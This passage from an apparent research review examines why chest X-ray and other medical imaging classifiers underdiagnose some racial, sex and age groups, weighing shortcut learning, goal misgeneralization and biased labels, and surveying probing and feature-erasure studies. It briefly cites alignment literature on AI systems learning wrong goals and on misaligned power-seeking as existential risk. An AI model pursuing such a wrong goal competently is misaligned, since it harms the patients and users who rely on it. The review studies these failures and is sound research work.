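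A classifier doesn't take a sequence of actions that could be tested for a goal, and a table of images and answers describes its behavior as well as any goal would. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, but with the emphasis on shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies (a policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does). An X-ray classifier certainly has a policy, but it is much less clear whether it has anything like a reward function of its own.

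Hadshar (2023) reports the same difficulty in practice in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, which draws on a literature review and interviews with six AI researchers. Hadshar argues that in real settings, a model that has learned the wrong goal often becomes less capable too. A classifier that has learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer will be bad at detecting cancer once the rulers are gone, which could be described as a failure of either goal or capability. Hadshar cites the Covid-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues as an example of goal misgeneralization, although the study supports the first view equally well.

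Hadshar also points out that researchers have only behavioural evidence of wrong goals. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, said in one of the interviews that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal". The system might just be following the wrong heuristic, and she described the term as something of a shorthand. Her team's definition of goal misgeneralization never required an inner goal, so it can still cover a biased classifier, but the label adds no information about how the network works inside.

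Hadshar also argues that systems with badly wrong goals are unlikely to reach users if their capabilities fail too. This is more reassuring about classifiers that rely on rulers than about those that rely on race, since developers who tested only at the training hospital would choose the classifier that uses group membership.

In a short online post, *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposes separating the failures by scoring a system's robustness on two scales, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended goal, but admits that neither has an obvious measure. In the comments, two readers disagree about a classifier that misreads a doctored picture of a panda. One calls this a failure of capability, because a classifier has no goals. The other asks why it is not a failure of objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately.

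The first reader answers that people can often make a good guess by experimenting with fine-tuning or prompting. If a little tuning restores the right behaviour, the ability was probably there already. This is the same idea as the DeepMind team's definition of capability. Another commenter suggests a more elaborate measure for agents, which is to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, train a new system to pursue it, and count the training steps the new system needs to catch up.

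The simpler test is practical for an X-ray classifier. Researchers could freeze the feature extractor, refit the final layer on a few hundred images from the new hospital, and see whether errors in the disadvantaged group fall. They would need to compare the result with a network trained from scratch on the same images, because those images might teach a new skill as well as bring out an existing one. No one has specified how little retraining counts as "quickly". A fall in errors would also establish only the second condition, that the classifier could detect the disease in that group. It would not show that the classifier had been doing some other task near-optimally before the refit.

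### A reason to keep the distinction

If the two failures are hard to tell apart in a classifier, one might drop the distinction and speak only of shortcuts. Koch and colleagues keep it for agents because a capable agent with a wrong goal can do arbitrarily badly, while an incompetent one can only have accidents. That reason hardly applies to a classifier, whose worst output is a wrong number. At the new hospital, the group-using classifier still makes fewer wrong decisions (450) than a rule that labels everyone healthy (500).

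In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give a reason that carries over better: the same repair can affect the two failures differently. They consider a system that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the ratings are biased, better predictions could make matters worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. Measures that usually improve generalization may then be "ineffective or harmful".

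The two-hospital example can show the same effect in a classifier. Suppose its feature extractor identifies the group correctly for only 60% of patients in each group. The best score for a patient with the sign is then 0.61 if the extractor places the patient in group A and 0.53 if it places them in group B. Both scores are above the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier makes the same decisions as one that ignores the group, and at the new hospital it misses 50 of the 250 ill patients in group B. If developers then improve the extractor until it recognises the group every time, the scores become 0.73 and 0.31. The classifier now makes fewer mistakes at the training hospital but misses all 250 ill patients in group B at the new one.

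Real networks do not reliably follow this pattern. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the layers of RAD-DINO that encoded race most weakly gave the largest gaps. Foundation models and ordinary networks have similar racial gaps, which fits the claim that better features do not fix the problem, but faulty labels would produce the same result.

More varied training data is a safer repair because it can help whichever failure is present. The DeepMind team's main worry about this repair is that developers cannot foresee every kind of variety a system will need, but with race, sex and age, they at least know which correlations to vary.

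## Third view: the fault lies in the labels and the patient population

On the third view, a classifier may learn its target correctly and still treat groups unequally, because the inequality is already in the labels or in the mix of patients. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) calls this dataset bias. A network that made no mistakes on a biased dataset would still reproduce the bias, so a larger network or more patients from the same hospital would not help.

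### How groups can differ in the data

Researchers who hold this view reason with causal diagrams. An arrow from sunlight to skin damage, for example, means that changing people's exposure to the sun would change their chance of skin damage if everything else stayed the same. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) suggest finding the direction of the arrow between an image and its label by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change a biopsy result, so a label based on the biopsy reflects the disease, but it could change a dermatologist's opinion, so a label based on that opinion reflects the image and the person reading it. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests or other results.

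In Jones and colleagues' simplest diagram, the disease causes certain signs in the image and determines the label, while the patient's group causes other features, such as skin colour in a photograph. No arrow connects the group to the disease, its signs or the label. Once a network detects the signs, the group does not improve its prediction, so training does not favour using the group. If any one of the missing arrows is added, the best predictor on the training data uses the group. Jones and colleagues give two examples for each arrow.

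| What differs between groups | A difference that should hold elsewhere | A difference that need not |
|---|---|---|
| How often they have the disease | Older people have Alzheimer's disease more often | Unequal access to skin clinics affects which patients enter the data |
| How the disease looks | Breast density differs between men and women, which affects how cancer appears | Doctors in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease |
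| How doctors or software label it | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis | Labeling software handles reports in one language better than in another |

When a disease is more common in one group, the network learns different starting odds for each group, as does the classifier that uses group membership in the two-hospital example. This is a shortcut if the difference exists at only one hospital, but not if it holds wherever people will use the classifier. A network that infers age from a brain scan and adjusts its estimate of Alzheimer's risk is using a recognised risk factor, as a doctor would.

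When a disease looks different in different groups, the network learns to interpret the same sign differently for each. If the groups' bodies really differ, this is hardly a shortcut, because the network uses the group to help interpret signs of disease rather than replace them. In the ultrasound example, however, the network may identify a patient's location from scanner artefacts and interpret the scan as if the disease were at the stage when doctors there refer patients. Jones and colleagues know of no general fix for this except collecting better data. They add that a disease may be harder to detect in some groups than in others, so a gap in accuracy does not by itself show that a model is at fault.

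When labels follow different standards for different groups, the network learns those standards. Its answers match the labels, but the rule it has learned depends on the patient's group and fails wherever the labels are accurate. If doctors everywhere overlook a disease in the same group, the rule will appear to work at every hospital, because the labels all contain the same omission. "Shortcut" is the wrong word in that case, since the correlation also holds at other hospitals.

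In alignment terms, a wrong label is a misspecified goal rather than misgeneralization, and it can cause errors even without a distribution shift.

We cannot tell from the training data alone which arrow is present. In the two-hospital example, the training hospital labels 100 of every 1,000 patients in group B as ill. Perhaps 100 really are ill, or 125 are and the doctors missed a fifth of them. The images and labels could be identical in both cases, but a model that uses the group would give the correct risk in the first case and repeat the doctors' mistakes in the second. Jones and colleagues conclude that every method for reducing bias, and every measure of it, depends on assumptions about causes that the data cannot confirm.

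### How label errors affect a network

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment with deliberate label errors. The researchers used 11 pairings of an image collection with a patient attribute, and in each they relabeled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They then trained ten classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on the original labels.

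The harm depended on how easily a network could tell the groups apart. The altered labels did not significantly reduce accuracy where the AUROC for predicting the group was below 0.9, as it was for sex in retinal photographs (0.64) and age in skin images (0.80). Where the groups were easier to distinguish, accuracy fell more for the mislabeled group and stayed about the same for the other in most cases.

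For example, suppose that 80% of patients with a certain shadow on their X-ray are ill in both group A and group B, but the labels mark only 60% of such patients in group B as ill. If the network can identify the group, the scores that best fit the labels are 0.80 for group A and 0.60 for group B. If it can't, and the groups are equally large, the best score is 0.70 for everyone, so the correct labels in group A partly make up for the wrong ones in group B.

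Networks recognise race easily on chest X-rays, so classifiers trained on these images could readily learn label errors that affect one racial group. Race recognition therefore still matters under the third view, because a network that could not recognise race, or something closely related to it, would spread the effect of the errors across all patients.

It is less clear how many such errors real labels contain. The best evidence is that the gaps narrowed when Khosravi and colleagues relabeled MIMIC-CXR with a language model. But they extracted the new labels from the same radiology reports, so the new labels would still omit any disease the radiologists missed. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, classified 19% of the instances of bias in the studies it covered as label or annotation bias and 38% as unrepresentative data. These figures measure how often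 researchers report each kind of bias, not how much of the gaps it causes.

### The dispute over underdiagnosis

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raised the problem of labels in their own 2021 study. They noted that doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups that their networks did. The labels come from clinical records, so they may contain the same bias, which the networks could then amplify. The researchers also noted that no one had checked how well the labeling software worked for different groups. They expected similar results from any algorithm, because the disparities probably originate in the data.

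*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argues that the study's tests cannot reliably measure underdiagnosis if the labels are biased. The study split each collection at random, so its test labels contain the same kinds of errors as its training labels. Suppose a group has 100 ill patients and the labels record 25 of them as healthy. A network that reproduced the labels perfectly would seem to make no mistakes, while one that recognised all 100 would seem to raise 25 false alarms. The gaps can be interpreted as underdiagnosis only if the test labels are largely correct. The training labels would then be largely correct too, and the networks could not have learned a bias from them.

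This objection shows that the test is unreliable, but it does not explain the result. The more accurate network in the example would appear to overdiagnose the group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found more underdiagnosis and fewer false alarms in the groups they were concerned about.

The critics' other main objection is that the study used a single threshold for all patients, although the groups differ in age and in how often they are healthy. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of White patients, 9% of Asian patients and 9% of Black patients have the label "No Finding". Among women under 40, the figures are 15%, 14% and 21%. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that a single threshold will produce unequal error rates when groups differ this much. They expect a group that is healthy more often to have more underdiagnosis and fewer false alarms, which is the pattern the study found.

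However, a difference in prevalence does not produce unequal error rates by itself. The group-blind classifier in the two-hospital example misses 20% of ill patients in both groups, although the disease is four times as common in group A. The rates become unequal only when a classifier adjusts its scores to the group. The critics may therefore be describing how a demographic shortcut works rather than an alternative to one. Their explanation is a true alternative if ill patients differ between the groups, for example if those in one group have milder disease or more conditions that are hard to see. Some evidence suggests that the type of disease matters. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the ill patients their networks missed were more likely than ill patients in general to have a lung lesion, and less likely to have pleural effusion.

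Bernhardt and colleagues also question the quality of the labels. When researchers compared the CheXpert software with radiologists, its F1 score for "No Finding" was only 0.76, and labeling errors matter more in small groups. In a second comment, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu argued that the study should have accounted for confounders (*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, 2022).

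Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both comments. According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news article in The Pathologist, they accepted several points about prevalence, biased training data and the labeling software, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that people must address before using such models in clinics. Bernhardt and colleagues do not suggest that the models are fair. The two sides disagree mainly about what causes the gaps, and an ill patient misclassified as healthy may suffer the same harm whatever the cause.

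The three critics and a colleague later tested their explanation by resampling the test sets to balance race, age and disease prevalence. Glocker and colleagues report that this removed only part of the gaps. Sutariya and Petersen overstate the result when they cite that study and write that underdiagnosis gaps "tend to disappear" after such adjustments. Resampling doesn't change the network's scores, so the part of the gaps that disappeared probably reflects differences in the patients' ages and illnesses.

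### Cost as a label for need, and pain as a label for knee damage

A poorly chosen label can create a racial gap even when a program uses no images. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that health systems use to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

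Health care costs underestimate need when people have trouble getting care. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* attributes Black patients' lower past use of health care largely to barriers to access. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives this case as its example of label bias, which it defines as using a biased proxy in place of the ideal prediction target.

The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86%, so the original fault was mostly a misspecified target.

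The second case concerns knee X-rays, which radiologists grade for arthritis severity by looking for certain features. Black patients report more pain on average than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, or from knee damage that the grades don't measure. A network trained on the grades could not help distinguish between these explanations, because it would learn to miss any damage that the grades miss.

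In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' own pain scores instead. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes their method. They trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and validated it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295 people, all aged 45 to 79 with knee arthritis or a high risk of it. The racial difference in pain that remained after adjusting for severity was smaller when the researchers used the network's estimate of severity than when they used the radiologists' grade. This suggests that the standard grades miss some painful damage visible on the X-ray. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the study as an example of building an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity.

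Pain scores are also imperfect labels, because pain depends partly on things an X-ray can't show. A network could shrink the racial difference by recognising Black patients and predicting more pain for them, without finding any damage. The result is therefore convincing only if the network also predicts differences in pain among patients of the same race.

### Whether a model should ignore the group

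A model that ignores a real group difference may do worse. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue against requiring a network's features to be free of group information. In its strict form, this requirement means the features must have the same distribution in every group, so the classifier must label the same share of each group ill, even for a disease such as breast cancer that is far more common in women than in men.

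In the two-hospital example, 40% of group A and 10% of group B are ill. Even a classifier that could detect the disease perfectly would have to flag equal shares of both groups. If it flagged a quarter of each, then for every 1,000 people per group, it would miss 150 ill patients in group A and raise 150 false alarms in group B. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof that the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 30 percentage points here.

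A looser version requires the features to match only among ill patients and, separately, among healthy ones. This allows for differences in prevalence but not in how the disease appears. Suppose that ill patients in one group usually have severe disease and those in the other usually have mild disease. To make the features match, the network must represent some mild cases as severe, or the reverse, depending on the patient's group, which is the kind of unequal treatment the rule was meant to stop. The same problem arises if breast or fat tissue hides the disease more often in one group, since the network should then be less confident about that group.

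Petersen and colleagues also consider requiring that a prediction stay the same if, for example, only the patient's sex had been different. This requires deciding what a male version of a woman's X-ray would look like, including the torso, organs and typical signs of the disease. Changing everything that differs between the sexes leads back to the looser requirement and its problems. Changing only some of it needs a detailed and correct causal diagram, and they knew of no one who had done this in medical imaging.

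Petersen and colleagues suggest that encoding group information may even help. A network might learn only the physical differences that matter for a disease, on a continuous scale, instead of relying on broad social categories. This could work better for people who don't fit those categories, such as patients of mixed race. They call this a highly idealised view.

Jones and Glocker support part of this case with a proof. They show that if test patients resemble training patients, removing group information that an ordinary network would have used also removes information about the label. The network would have used the group information because it helped to predict the label, and it would help on the test patients too. The proof assumes unlimited data, but it helps to explain why studies that train and test on the same kind of data have found no consistent benefit from removing group information.

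Removing group information can help if the correlation disappears. Jones and Glocker also trained networks on biased data and tested them on data without that bias. Removing group information improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group without harming the other when the groups were easy to identify, but it made accuracy substantially worse for both when they were hard to identify.

### Calibration and equal error rates

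Under the looser requirement, error rates must be equal between groups at any threshold. This conflicts with calibration within each group when prevalence differs between groups. The two classifiers at the training hospital illustrate the conflict.

| | Uses group: A | Uses group: B | Ignores group: A | Ignores group: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for patients with the sign | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
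| Share of those patients who are ill | 73% | 31% | 73% | 31% |
| Average score of all ill patients | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Average score of all healthy patients | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The classifier that uses group membership is calibrated, but it gives ill patients in group A much higher scores than ill patients in group B. The group-blind classifier scores ill patients the same way in both groups but is not calibrated in either.

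No better scoring rule can avoid this, short of perfect prediction. Let *p* be a group's prevalence, *i* the average score of its ill patients and *h* the average score of its healthy ones. If the scores are calibrated, their average across the group equals the prevalence:

*p* × *i* + (1 − *p*) × *h* = *p*

Rearranging gives *p* / (1 − *p*) = *h* / (1 − *i*). If two groups have the same *i* and the same *h*, they must therefore have the same prevalence. The only exception is a classifier that always gives ill patients a score of 1 and healthy patients a score of 0.

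The conflict concerns scores, but a hospital may still be able to make decisions with equal error rates. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier that uses group membership flags everyone with the sign, so it misses 20% of ill patients in each group while its scores stay calibrated. Petersen and colleagues likewise argue that equal error rates do not require equal scores.

With real data, a single threshold may not achieve this, and the hospital might need a different one for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several objections to separate thresholds. Thresholds for small groups are uncertain, and each added attribute multiplies the number needed. Race and ethnicity have unclear boundaries, and how people identify themselves can vary with age and social position. Equalising both kinds of error may also require making some decisions at random, which would deliberately worsen the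 results for some groups.

Yang and colleagues found signs of the conflict in real classifiers. Among their models for "No Finding", those with smaller gaps in error rate tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race.

### When race stands in for local conditions

Race is harder to defend than age as a clue to disease because it often stands in for social conditions that vary from place to place. Older people have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease at any hospital, but a racial difference in prevalence may reflect who has insurance or can easily reach a clinic. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where racial identity or health insurance works differently. A classifier that is calibrated for each racial group in one city may therefore be badly calibrated in another, as the group-using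 classifier is at the new hospital.

Some medical societies have already stopped using race in clinical formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 that doctors should not consider race and ethnicity when interpreting lung function tests. The panel wanted to address the underdiagnosis of lung disease in Black patients.

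Petersen and colleagues agree that race is a social category, so they would prefer that a network learn relevant physical differences rather than rely on recorded race. But networks may recognise race partly from the X-ray view and exposure settings, which depend on the hospital's practices as well as its patients' bodies. Features learned from these cues could be as specific to one place as social conditions are.

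Jones and colleagues suggest imagining people using the classifier in an unbiased setting, and asking whether the link between group and disease would still exist there. If the link would remain, the model should use it. Someone who knows the disease and the hospitals has to answer that question, and Jones and colleagues expect that a medical ethicist will often also have to help.

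## Does a disease model use the group information it holds?

The first two views assume that a disease classifier relies on the patient's group, while the third does not require that assumption. Evidence on whether real classifiers rely on race, sex or age could therefore favour one view over another. So far, the answer is fairly clear for age and unsettled for race.

### What a successful probe leaves open

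A probe can predict race from a disease classifier's features, but Glocker and colleagues showed that it does almost as well with features unrelated to medicine. They fitted the same kind of probe to four versions of a DenseNet-121 and tested each on CheXpert patients. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the others.

| Feature extractor | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
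| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained only on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network in the third row was trained on photographs and no X-rays, so it cannot have learned to detect race in X-rays. The results for sex were similar, with an AUROC above 0.90 for this network. A successful probe is therefore little evidence that a disease classifier uses the group information.

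This comparison suggests that training on disease added little information about race to the features. Sutariya and Petersen take this as a sign that racial shortcut learning happened only to a minor degree, if at all. But the features contained information about race from the start, and the final layer could have used it without the extractor learning any more about race.

### Comparing networks and resampling patients

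Glocker and colleagues then looked at error rates for signs that the model relied on group information, first by changing the training hospital. On CheXpert patients, a network trained on CheXpert caught 71% of pleural effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients. One trained on MIMIC-CXR caught 69% and 74%. Because the gap was similar for both networks, they suggest that it may come from the test patients rather than from a bias in the model. However, effusion is less common among Black patients than White patients at both hospitals, so both networks could have learned the same race cue.

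When they resampled the test patients to balance age and disease prevalence, the gap for "No Finding" nearly closed. In CheXpert, the share of ill Black patients called healthy fell from 23% to 20%, the same as for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, it fell from 25% to 21%, compared with 20% for White patients. The gap for pleural effusion remained after resampling. In CheXpert, the networks detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients, and in MIMIC-CXR they detected 80% and 85%.

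The "No Finding" result may reflect age rather than race. Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than the other groups, and younger patients are more often healthy. A network that relied on age would therefore underdiagnose Black patients more often, even without using race. The gap for effusion is harder to explain without reliance on race, but it could also come from milder effusions or label errors, which resampling cannot correct.

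Another test used a network trained to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as the ordinary classifier, but its AUROC was about 0.17 higher for race and 0.07 higher for sex than that of a probe on the ordinary classifier. This suggests that the ordinary classifier's features encode race only weakly, since the probe should have come closer if they encoded it strongly. A weak signal can still shift a score, however.

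Finally, the researchers reduced each network's 1,024 features to the few directions in which patients varied most, and plotted the patients along them. In the ordinary classifier, the main direction separated ill patients from healthy ones. The researchers saw no pattern by race or sex, but younger patients clustered with the healthy ones. In the jointly trained network, sex, disease and race mostly lay along different directions, as would be expected if the disease prediction did not need sex or race.

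Plots can hide small effects, so Glocker and colleagues also ran statistical tests. The scores for pleural effusion differed significantly between Black and White patients even in the resampled data. They report no strong evidence that the classifiers use race, but warn that their methods could miss a weak link.

### Changing how strongly a network encodes the group

Brown and colleagues changed the network instead of inspecting it. Their method, shortcut testing (ShorT), adds a second final layer that predicts age from the same features the disease layer uses. During training, the age layer's errors also adjust the feature extractor, and the researchers multiply that adjustment by a factor they choose. A positive factor makes the features carry more information about age, while a negative factor reverses the adjustment so that they carry less.

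They trained five networks at each of 25 factors. For each network, they measured how well a probe could predict age and how steeply the disease classifier's error rates changed with age. If the classifier relies on age, its error rates should change more steeply with age in networks that encode age more strongly. If it doesn't, the strength of the encoding should make no consistent difference.

To check the method, they also removed some patients from the training data to make the link between age and effusion stronger or weaker. In the table, a positive correlation means networks with stronger encoding had larger gaps.

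| Disease and training data | Group information | Difference between ill and healthy patients | Correlation of encoding with gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, balanced | Age | Ages roughly matched | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Effusion, original | Age | Ill 3 years older | 0.22 |
| Effusion, biased | Age | Ill 11 years older | 0.67 |
| Acne, original | Age | Ill 19 years younger | 0.18 (not significant) |
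| Enlarged heart, original | Race, Black or White | Not reported | 0.47 |

The effusion results are good evidence that networks learn to rely on age when it helps predict effusion in the training data. They also show that encoding age is, by itself, weak evidence that a network relies on it. Among networks whose probes predicted age to within about nine years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

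The acne result is less clear than the label "not significant" suggests. Its correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.07) is close to the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that Brown and colleagues count as a shortcut for effusion. The method may have missed a weak shortcut for acne or picked up noise for effusion.

The last row is the most direct evidence that a disease classifier can rely on race. Using CheXpert, Brown and colleagues found that networks that encoded race more strongly had larger gaps between Black and White patients in detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). Some networks had smaller gaps than the original network with no loss of AUROC, so race was contributing to the gap but adding little to accuracy. Yang and colleagues likewise found a correlation between encoding and error gaps.

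This result covers only one disease at one hospital. The researchers tested all the networks on the same 3,818 patients, so the small p-value shows that the pattern is consistent across networks, not that it would appear in other patients. They had also trained some of the networks to encode race more strongly than usual, so the trend across all the networks does not show how much an ordinary one relies on race. Brown and colleagues say that the method detects a shortcut but does not measure its size.

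### Removing the group from frozen features

Kim and colleagues measured how much worse a network's disease predictions became when they removed a patient characteristic from its features. They ran six foundation models on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection the models had not been trained on. The study covered ten findings and 24 characteristics, 20 of which were other illnesses. For each characteristic, they used a linear formula to predict every feature from it, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new final layer on what remained.

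A probe could recognise sex with an AUROC of 0.94, yet removing sex reduced the AUROC for disease by less than 0.001 on average. The probe could tell Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.83. Removing race reduced the disease AUROC by 0.0015, and removing age reduced it by 0.012. Heart failure was harder to recognise than sex or race, with an AUROC of 0.77, but removing it caused the largest reduction, 0.018. The ranking of characteristics was nearly the same in all six models, which suggests that it depends more on the data than on the network.

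Kim and colleagues explain the ranking by how strongly each characteristic is associated with the findings, measured by an odds ratio. Differences in this association accounted for 51% of the variation in the losses. The explanation works well for sex, which is only weakly associated with the ten findings. It works less well for race. On average, race was about as strongly associated with the findings as age was (0.24 and 0.23 on a logarithmic scale), but removing age caused a loss eight times as large. Kim and colleagues suggest that race is associated with only a few of the findings, and largely through other illnesses.

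A small loss of AUROC can accompany a large effect on decisions. Suppose the sign from the two-hospital example indicated pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, where effusion appears in 27% of scans from White patients and 16% of scans from Black patients. If a fifth of the scans came from Black patients, using race would raise AUROC only from 0.800 to 0.815. But a patient with the sign would score 0.60 if White and 0.43 if Black, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag every White patient with the sign and no Black patient with it. The average loss that Kim and colleagues measured for race is a tenth of this 0.015 difference, which suggests weak use of race for most findings but does not rule out an effect on patients whose scores are near the threshold.

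Kim and colleagues also tested whether removing race would narrow the racial gap in AUROC. The average gap barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) widened it to 0.079. They conclude that the gap comes from differences in the patients' findings and labels rather than from direct use of race.

This test could not have detected the kind of reliance in the two-hospital example, where the AUROC gap between groups is zero whether or not the classifier uses the group, and reliance appears only in error rates. Much of the gap that Kim and colleagues measured may also be due to chance, judging by Lotfinia and colleagues' estimates for the same collection.

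### What linear erasure leaves behind

Subtracting a linear prediction is a form of linear erasure, which makes the features' averages the same in every group. The best-known method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), does this while changing the features as little as possible. On the data used to fit the erasure, no linear probe can then predict the group better than guessing.

Researchers often check an erasure by confirming that a linear probe fails. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that the probe is guaranteed to fail on the data used to fit the erasure, so its failure there is no evidence that the information has gone. A more flexible probe may still find it. After Kim and colleagues removed race and sex, a small neural network could still recognise race with an AUROC of 0.91 and sex with an AUROC of 0.97. Kim's team repeated the experiment for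 five characteristics with a nonlinear form of erasure, and sex and race still mattered least, so the ranking does not seem to be a product of the linear method.

The other problem arises when the disease is more common in one group. Suppose that a disease score calculated from the erased features averages *h* for healthy patients and *h* + *d* for ill ones, in both groups. If *p* is the prevalence in a group, that group's average score is *h* + *pd*. Erasure forces the two groups' averages to be equal:

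*h* + *p*<sub>A</sub>*d* = *h* + *p*<sub>B</sub>*d*

This requires either equal prevalence or *d* = 0, and a score with *d* = 0 has the same average for ill and healthy patients. He and colleagues thus prove that, unless the groups have the same prevalence, a useful linear score cannot be both equal on average between groups and equal between equally ill patients of different groups. This result is a linear version of the conflict that Petersen and colleagues describe for group-free features.

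In the two-hospital example, 40% of group A and 10% of group B are ill. If *d* is the same in both groups, erasure makes patients in group B score 0.3*d* higher than equally ill patients in group A. Because erasure raises scores in the group with less disease, it narrows any gap caused by low scores in that group, whatever made them low. A smaller gap after erasure therefore does not prove that the classifier relied on group information.

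He and colleagues tested their argument using chest drains instead of a demographic group. In 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of images with a drain showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE removed the overall difference between images with and without a drain, a classifier could still detect drains among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative, which removes the difference separately among ill and healthy patients, restored most of the accuracy in detecting collapsed lungs that was lost with LEACE.

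### Underdiagnosis after erasure

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, measured how erasure affects underdiagnosis, which is closer to the harm in question than AUROC is. Using X-rays of 15,000 CheXpert patients, they removed age, sex and race together from the features of two foundation models, and trained small neural networks on the features before and after the removal. The table shows how much higher each group's underdiagnosis rate was than the comparison group's. The comparison group was patients aged 60 to 80 for age and White patients for race.

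| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

With BiomedCLIP, the reduction for patients under 40 appeared in all three repetitions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.073 to 0.153. The change for Black patients with BiomedCLIP was inconclusive because its interval included zero. Erasure lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02.

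Askari and Golnari removed all three characteristics together, so even a clear reduction for Black patients would not have shown that the model relied on race. Black patients in CheXpert are younger on average, so removing age alone might narrow the racial gap.

The age result probably reflects some real reliance on age, but the shift that He and colleagues describe may account for part of it. Young patients are healthy more often, so erasure lowers their "No Finding" scores, and the classifier then labels fewer of them healthy. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients over 80 went from 0.027 below the comparison group's before erasure to 0.035 above it afterwards, which is what overcorrection would produce.

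The erasure was also incomplete. A small neural network could still predict age with an AUROC of 0.69 from RAD-DINO's features and 0.56 from BiomedCLIP's. For sex, the figures were 0.99 and 0.79. RAD-DINO kept more of the information and its gaps shrank less. This is consistent with the disease models relying on the information that remained, but two models are too few to establish that.

### Matching patients before erasing

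A loss of accuracy after erasure has two possible explanations. The classifier may have used age because age predicted the disease in the data. Or the disease may change the image in some of the same ways as ageing, so removing age also removes signs of disease. Glaucoma and ageing, for example, both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Ritvij Sharma, in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the first a shortcut and the second an overlap, and proposes a test to tell them apart.

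1. Train a simple classifier on a foundation model's frozen features and measure its AUROC for the disease.
2. Find the average difference in features between men and women, and between people over and under 60. Remove both directions, retrain the classifier and record the loss of AUROC.
3. Pair each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by no more than two years. Age and sex then no longer predict the disease. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on these pairs alone.
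4. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the patients, erase the resulting directions in the same way, and subtract the average loss. Removing any two directions costs some accuracy, and this step corrects for that.
5. Repeat with 20 different sets of pairs and average the results.

In step 3, a shortcut should stop mattering because it no longer helps, but an overlap should still matter because the signs of disease are still in the image. Matching also avoids the forced shift in scores, since the disease is then about equally common at every age and in both sexes.

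Sharma tested three foundation models on each of four tasks, which makes 12 settings. The table gives the range of losses across the three models.

| Task | Loss of AUROC, all patients | Extra loss, matched on age | Extra loss, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K collection | 0.008 to 0.022 | Up to 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA collection | 0.032 to 0.090 | None | Too few pairs |
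| Enlarged heart, NIH X-rays | Up to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| Effusion, NIH X-rays | 0.013 to 0.022 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

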